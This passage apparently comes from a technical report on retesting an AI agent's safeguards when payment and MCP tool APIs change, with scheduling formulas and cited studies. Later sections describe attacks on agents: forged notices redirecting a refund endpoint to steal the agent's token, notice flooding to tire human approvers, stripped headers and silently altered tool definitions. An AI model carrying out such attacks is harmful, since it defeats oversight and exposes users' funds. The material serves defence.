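- Coverage is the share of safety-relevant changes for which the trigger fires. If 12 such changes affect the shop's agent in a year and the provider's changelog mentions six of them, the changelog's coverage is 50 per cent.
- Precision is the share of the trigger's alerts that concern a safety-relevant change. If the changelog had 60 entries that year, a team that retested after every entry would get a precision of 10 per cent.
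- Warning time is how far ahead of the change the team can read the signal. It is enough only if it is longer than the team needs to test and repair the safeguard.

A team can calculate precision from a log of its alerts and their outcomes. Coverage is harder to measure because changes the trigger missed don't appear in that log. The team has to count the changes it found in other ways, such as scheduled retests and customer complaints, and even then its estimate of coverage will probably be too high.

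Some triggers can't detect an entire kind of change. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. None contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A team that watched only the registry could learn that a refund server had a new version, but not that its operator had rewritten the refund tool.

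A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still have poor precision. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 notices a year and 12 of them matter. A filter that keeps all 12 and wrongly keeps a tenth of the others will produce 111 alerts, of which about 11 per cent matter.

### From a notice to a test run

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Record what each safeguard assumes, next to the endpoint concerned and the test that checks it.
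2. Collect new versions, headers, changelog entries and tool definitions.
3. Convert each notice into an event record with the same fields.
4. Match the event to the assumptions it could affect.
5. Choose the tests.
6. Set a deadline.
7. Restrict the action if the tests haven't passed by then.
8. Log the event, the tests, the results and the versions in use.

For the shop's refund rule, the record of assumptions could look like this:

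| Assumption | Where it applies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts are in cents | Create refund | Refund 499 dollars and check the balance |
| A request without an amount fails | Create refund | Send one |
| Staff can cancel a mistaken refund | Dashboard | Cancel one |
| The token reaches one account | Every endpoint | Try an order from another account |
| An error means that nothing happened | Create refund | Cut the connection after payment and count the refunds |

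This record should also include the agent's memory. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that stored patterns of tool use become invalid when an API changes, and calls version tracking for them essential but rarely implemented. If the agent has stored a note that refunds fail without an amount, that note relies on the same assumption as the approval rule.

Ordinary software should collect the change signals. As tianpan.co's *The Deprecation Notice Your Agent Can't Read* (2026) observes, a model never receives a `Sunset` header unless a developer includes it in the model's input, and even then the model does not reliably act on it. The software has to store each header with the request that produced it, because the same address may send headers in response to some requests and not others. For example, specification.website, which publishes *deprecation and sunset*,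 runs an MCP server that sends the `Deprecation` and `Sunset` headers only when a client uses the protocol's old opening handshake. A script that checked the same address with a modern client would receive neither header.

The response in which the provider announced the retirement of its refund endpoint produces two events, one for the deprecation date and one for the sunset. The sunset event could look like this:

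```
provider:      payments company
endpoint:      create refund
source:        Sunset header
change:        endpoint retires
first seen:    2026-10-15
takes effect:  2027-04-01
confirmed by:  nobody yet
```

The rest fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
once a day:
    for notice in new_notices(versions, headers, changelogs, tools):
        event = normalise(notice)
        affected = assumptions about event.endpoint
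        if event.endpoint is unknown:
            affected = all assumptions about event.provider
        tests = tests_for(affected) + new_tests_from(event)
        due = event.takes_effect - lead_time
        if event.takes_effect is unknown or due has passed:
            due = today
        schedule(tests, due)
        log(event, tests, due)

before each risky action:
    if a test that is due has not passed,
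       or the last full pass is older than max_age:
        require approval
```

`lead_time` is the time the team needs between passing the tests and the API change, for example to move the agent to a new endpoint. `max_age` is the longest the team trusts a test result when no signal has arrived. The final check runs before each action, so a broken collector can't leave the agent unrestricted for long. If the daily job stops, the last test result eventually exceeds `max_age` and the approval step returns automatically.

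### Matching events to assumptions

The procedure's precision depends mostly on matching. The best evidence comes from *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which studies skills, the written procedures that agents reuse for tasks such as deploying a service. Its system, SkillGuard, extracts the addresses, versions and settings that a skill mentions, then separates those the skill depends on from those it only mentions, as in a comment or an example. It raises an alert only if a change affects something the skill depends on.

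Fan and colleagues compared this with other methods on changes whose old and new values they knew:

| Method | Outdated skills found | False alarms on unaffected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning declared packages, as dependency bots do | 11% | 10% |
| Checking every value the skill mentions | 30% | 40% |
| Extracting the assumptions in a single pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with the best of five models | 76% | 0% |

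With the weakest model, SkillGuard found only 24 per cent. Fan and colleagues also ran it on 49 real skills without specifying what had changed. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, and missed 10 of the 22 outdated ones. If "matters" means that the skill needs repair, its precision was 86 per cent and its coverage 55 per cent. This mode compares a skill with the current state of the world, so it would usually detect a change only after the change took effect.

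A safeguard team can also record dependencies first and check them afterwards, but it can't expect to match the study's numbers. The study's eight kinds of change include moved addresses, new versions and altered schemas, but none covers a change in what an action does. The matcher also mainly compares text, and a changelog entry about "instant settlement" shares no words with the assumption that staff can cancel a refund. A person should therefore read every changelog entry for the few endpoints that can move money or destroy data, whether or not the software finds a match.

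### Choosing the tests

Regression test selection, a long-standing problem in software engineering, means picking from an existing set the tests whose results a change could alter. When developers change their own code, a tool can trace which tests run the changed lines. The shop can't trace the provider's code this way from outside, so it has to rely on the links it recorded between assumptions and tests.

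*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly proposes selecting tests by risk category for teams whose software depends on a language model that the vendor updates. In its small manual trial, database and login functions stayed stable across Claude models while tasks with structured output changed more, so a team with limited time would have done well to start with structured output. But one database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that a silent change in the vendor's infrastructure was the cause, though two runs can't rule out ordinary variation in the model's output.

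Running only selected tests can also miss side effects. A team that reran only its deletion tests after Railway's 48-hour change would have missed the scripts that began to fail when they created a replacement volume. Selected tests give a quick answer after an event, but the full set should still run whenever a result reaches its maximum age.

### Restricting the action until the tests pass

While a retest is pending, the shop can require approval for every refund, lower the limit from 500 dollars to 50, keep the agent on an older pinned version, or block the tool. A narrow restriction is less disruptive. If only the refund endpoint has changed, the agent can still answer complaints and look up orders.

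The restriction must not depend on the assumption in doubt. Suppose the provider switches refund amounts from cents to whole dollars, and the shop responds by requiring an employee to approve every refund. If the approval screen still divides by 100, it will show a 4,000-dollar refund as 40 dollars, and the employee may approve it. To avoid this, the screen could show the order's price next to the refund, or staff could issue refunds from the provider's dashboard until the tests pass.

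Regulated industries already base permission to use a system on its current test status. Banks keep an inventory of their statistical models with the validation status of each. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that this status can go out of date when an outside company updates the language model behind an agent, because the update doesn't go through the bank's own change control. The paper proposes an inventory that controls the agents directly, so that an agent without a valid status can't run. If an agent fails validation, the system also blocks every agent that depends on it.

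Similar duties can apply to other regulated software. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), a product can pass its tests and later degrade without any change to its own code, and a significant shift in behaviour may oblige the company to reassess the product or notify the regulator. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, links each conclusion to its assumptions. If an assumption fails, engineers have to revisit every conclusion that relies on it. The shop's record of assumptions similarly shows what one refund rule depends on.

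### Which signal leads to which retest

| Signal | What to retest | Deadline | Until the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset date in the future | The safeguard on the replacement endpoint, and the agent's response when the old one fails | Before the agent moves | The agent stays on the old endpoint |
| Deprecation date already past | The safeguard on the current endpoint, repeatedly until the agent moves | Within a week | Approval for actions that nobody can undo |
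| New dated version | Old and new versions side by side | Before the upgrade, or before the old version expires | The pin stays |
| Package update | The tools and commands that the package provides | Before installation | The old lock file stays |
| Changed tool definition | The agent's choice of calls, and the rule that checks them | Before the agent sees the definition | The tool stays disabled |
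| Changelog entry on deletion, money, permissions or defaults | Existing tests for that action, plus one written from the entry | Before the effective date, or the same day if it has passed | Approval for that action |
| No signal | Everything, against the live API or its test environment | The maximum age | Approval once the result is too old |

The team can keep the old behaviour of a package or a pinned version while it tests. It can't do this when a change applies to every client, so it restricts the affected action when a changelog lists such a change. The retest deadline is short if the deprecation date has passed, because the team can no longer count on the old behaviour.

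### Working back from a sunset date

The shop read both headers on 15 October 2026. They gave 1 October 2026 as the deprecation date and 1 April 2027 as the sunset date, so the warning time was 168 days for the sunset and minus 14 days for the deprecation.

The shop expects to need one week to retest its safeguards on the replacement endpoint, up to four weeks to repair anything that fails, and two weeks to move the agent over gradually. It adds two weeks at the end, because a resource can disappear before its sunset date. That makes nine weeks, which the shop counts back from 1 April:

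| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Deadline for retesting the current endpoint, then weekly retests |
| 28 January 2027 | Retests on the replacement begin |
| 4 February | Reserve for failures begins |
| 4 March | The safeguard must have passed, and the agent begins to move |
| 18 March | The agent stops using the old endpoint, and its weekly retests end |
| 1 April | Sunset |

If the tests still fail on 4 March, the agent stays on the old endpoint, and staff will have to issue refunds by hand once that endpoint shuts down. If everything passes in the first week, the shop can move the agent in February and skip several weekly retests.

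The software should recalculate these dates whenever the header changes. If the provider brought the sunset forward to 1 March, the retests would have to begin on 28 December, when half the team may be on holiday. Time would also be short if the agent had first called the endpoint on 10 March. The shop would then have had 22 days for nine weeks of work, and would have done better to block the tool and plan without it.

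### Changes that no signal announces

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found silent changes in MCP servers even when their versions were pinned. The study pinned 16 published servers to exact versions and recorded how their 59 read-only tools answered the same set of requests, sent eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers changed by more than their usual variation. Three of these were weather tools with legitimate new content, and one recommended AWS documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation at the same version, because a component accepted two major versions of a library that word error messages differently. None of the changes looked malicious.

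At that rate, an agent with 20 such tools would have about 11 of them change each year, though few of these changes would alter the harm an action can do. Nobody seems to have measured how many safety-relevant changes affect a typical agent, or what share of them providers announce, so the following figures are only illustrative.

Suppose 12 safety-relevant changes a year affect the agent and providers announce 60 per cent of them, leaving 4.8 silent changes. If the team retests every 30 days and a silent change is equally likely to arrive on any day of the cycle, it goes undetected for 15 days on average. The yearly total is 4.8 × 15 = 72 change-days, where a change-day is one undetected change in force for one day. Retesting every 7 days reduces the average to 3.5 days and the total to 4.8 × 3.5 = 16.8 change-days.

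In general, with N changes a year, a share c that providers announce, and T days between retests, the yearly total is N × (1 − c) × T ÷ 2. This assumes that:

- the team retests announced changes, and repairs any fault, before they take effect
- a retest always detects a change
- the team fixes or restricts the safeguard on the day it finds the problem.

The assumption about announced changes fails when the notice comes late. Railway's entry, for example, appeared at least two days after the change, so it leaves at least two change-days, though that is much better than 15.

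A retest can miss a change that affects only some inputs. If a change affects a share φ of inputs, a test of m random inputs has a 1 − (1 − φ)^m chance of detecting it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested tools that behaved differently on only some inputs, and their live measurements followed this curve. If a change affects one input in 20, a test of eight random inputs detects it about 34 per cent of the time, 32 inputs about 81 per cent, and 64 about 96 per cent.

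If each retest detects a change with probability q, the average delay is T × (1/q − 1/2), which is half a cycle plus a full cycle for every miss. With a weekly retest that finds a change half the time, the average delay rises from 3.5 to 10.5 days and the total from 16.8 to 50.4 change-days. This holds only if each run uses fresh inputs, because a fixed set that misses a change once will usually keep missing it.

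A team can use the formula to choose a maximum age. If the shop accepts 20 change-days a year, T is 2 × 20 ÷ 4.8, or about eight days. But this is based on an average. In the worst case, a change arrives just after a retest and goes untested for the whole cycle. If the shop never has more than 2,000 dollars a day available for refunds and could bear a loss of 10,000, it should retest at least every five days. A tool that only reads opening hours can go months between retests.

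### Could frequent retesting replace the signals?

If a team can retest every day, it may wonder why it should read changelogs at all. The illustrative figures partly support this view:

| Change-days a year | Retest every 30 days | Retest every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar only | 180 | 42 |
| Calendar and signals | 72 | 16.8 |

Retesting weekly without change signals works better than retesting monthly with them. A team that has neither frequent retests nor change signals, and can set up only one, should start with frequent retests because they don't depend on the provider disclosing its changes.

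Signals can still save work. With scheduled tests alone, the team would have to run the full tests every 12 days, or about 30 times a year, to reach 72 change-days. With signals, it needs about 12 scheduled runs and 7.2 triggered ones. When every alert triggers a full run, signals reduce the number of runs only if at least 40 per cent of alerts matter. Running only a few selected tests for each alert lowers that threshold considerably.

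Retesting on a calendar schedule also gives no warning of upcoming changes. A refund endpoint with a sunset date of 1 April can pass every test until 31 March, which would leave the shop one day to do nine weeks of work.

The strongest reason to keep the signals is that repeated tests may never reach the changed behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks and secretly replaced some of its tools with versions that returned wrong values. Without a check, 15 tasks received at least one wrong value. A check that compared each tool with its recorded answers, using up to 512 requests, reduced this to nine. All the remaining errors came from two tools. The test requests for one were about an object that nobody had created, and the other accepted only seven different requests. Running the same tests more often would not have caught these errors, but the team could have learned what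 to try from a changelog. The benchmark scored every task as successful in every run, so a team that watched only for failed tasks would have seen no problem.

These checks used read-only tools or copies of tools that the researchers could reset. The shop cannot safely test refunds in production, so it depends on the provider's test environment, which may differ from the live API.

### Alert fatigue

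Dependency-update bots show how much work an automatic trigger can create for people. GitHub's Dependabot opens a pull request (a proposed code change) when a project could move to a newer version of a package. It opened over 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025).

Dependency bots do get projects to update. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, in which projects with automated pull requests updated their packages 1.6 times as often as projects without notifications, although developers accepted only about a third of the requests. Developers worried mainly about breaking changes, unclear consequences and the effort of migrating. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) also found that projects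 fell less far behind after adopting Dependabot, but developers tended to configure it to send fewer notifications, and 11.3 per cent of projects had abandoned it for an alternative.

This is partly because Dependabot alerts projects that use a package, whether or not the change affects them. GitHub expected that a rule to dismiss false positives automatically would cut alerts for npm packages by only about 15 per cent.

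A safeguard team has an advantage over these developers because its trigger can start a test without anyone having to read a notice. A false alert then uses a few minutes of computing, and a person is notified only if a test fails. This doesn't work for tests that need people, such as asking a morning reviewer to restore a deleted volume. The team should save those for events that match an assumption about deletion.

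Ranking events by how much they could matter also helps. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's data with more than one version, 36.4 per cent had changed their description in the registry, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. People asked to review every such edit would soon stop looking. Only 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name. This is serious because the agent may send its token to the new host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and Kraishan recommends asking the user to consent again.

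Servers that changed silently in this way also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. The scanner was right only 56 per cent of the time in a hand-checked sample, and the link may only reflect careless maintenance, but a team with too many servers to test at once could reasonably start with these.

Dependabot users can also set a cooldown, which delays updates and groups them together. A team can delay package updates this way because the old version keeps working, but not changes to a hosted API, which may already be in force when the notice arrives.

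### Forged and mistaken notices

Once notices can trigger restrictions and migrations, a false one can do damage. An intermediary may insert a header, or an attacker may edit a linked page. Dalal and Wilde warn developers not to assume that linked content is secure unless the server delivers it over HTTPS. They also advise consulting the provider, where possible, about the effects of a coming deprecation. Wilde adds that a client should check that it applies a linked retirement policy only to the resources the policy covers, so that the policy can't "hijack" others by supplying a new address for them.

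The most dangerous forged notice for the shop is one that gives a false new address for its refund endpoint, because the agent would send its token there. The shop can schedule tests in response to an unconfirmed notice, but before changing the address, it should confirm the change in the provider's documentation, using a link it already had. Before relaxing a rule in response to a notice that an action has become safer, the shop should confirm that notice the same way.

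An attacker could also flood the shop with false sunset dates to keep every refund waiting for approval, until tired employees approve refunds without reading the requests. In the procedure above, a false notice about the refund endpoint causes one test run, and the restriction ends when the tests pass. The software should treat repeated notices about the same change as one event and tell the team if the number of notices suddenly rises.

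The opposite attack removes a notice, for example by stripping the `Sunset` header from responses. The shop can't detect this from the responses alone, because they look like those of a provider that never sends the header. A script that fetches the same endpoint through another network might find the difference, and the maximum age limits the damage if it doesn't.

### Agent safeguards that already use change signals

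No published agent safeguard seems to collect a provider's API versions, retirement headers and changelog entries and use them to schedule its own retests, but several systems do part of this.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, describes how ordinary clients typically don't recheck a tool's complete definition before each call once a user has approved it, so an edited schema or description doesn't trigger a new approval request. MCP Hangar's digests are one way to close this gap.

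MintMCP's *Tool change notifications* describes a commercial product that compares each new list of tools with the stored one and sends an alert through Slack when they differ. It sends one alert per distinct change, even if a server keeps switching back and forth. Administrators can have new tools arrive disabled until someone enables them. The documentation describes this hold only for new tools, so a customer should assume that a reworded description of an existing tool can reach the agent before anyone reads the alert. The product does not test the customer's safeguards.

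SkillGuard matches change events to recorded assumptions, but it repairs an agent's procedures and doesn't test its safeguards. The check by Chen, Zhang and colleagues blocks calls to tools whose behaviour has changed, even if nobody announced the change. It also blocks legitimate updates until someone records new reference answers.

The proposal by Narayanan and Nagaraj comes closest to the full procedure. Their system regularly checks with the model's provider for a version change and, if it finds one, updates the agent's status automatically. It also runs on every edit to an agent's configuration. But it monitors only the model, not the APIs the agent acts on, so it would miss a shorter undo period or a new default for refunds unless the agent's reasoning also changed. They tested it only in a simulation of 17 agents, where one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it and left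 the other ten running.
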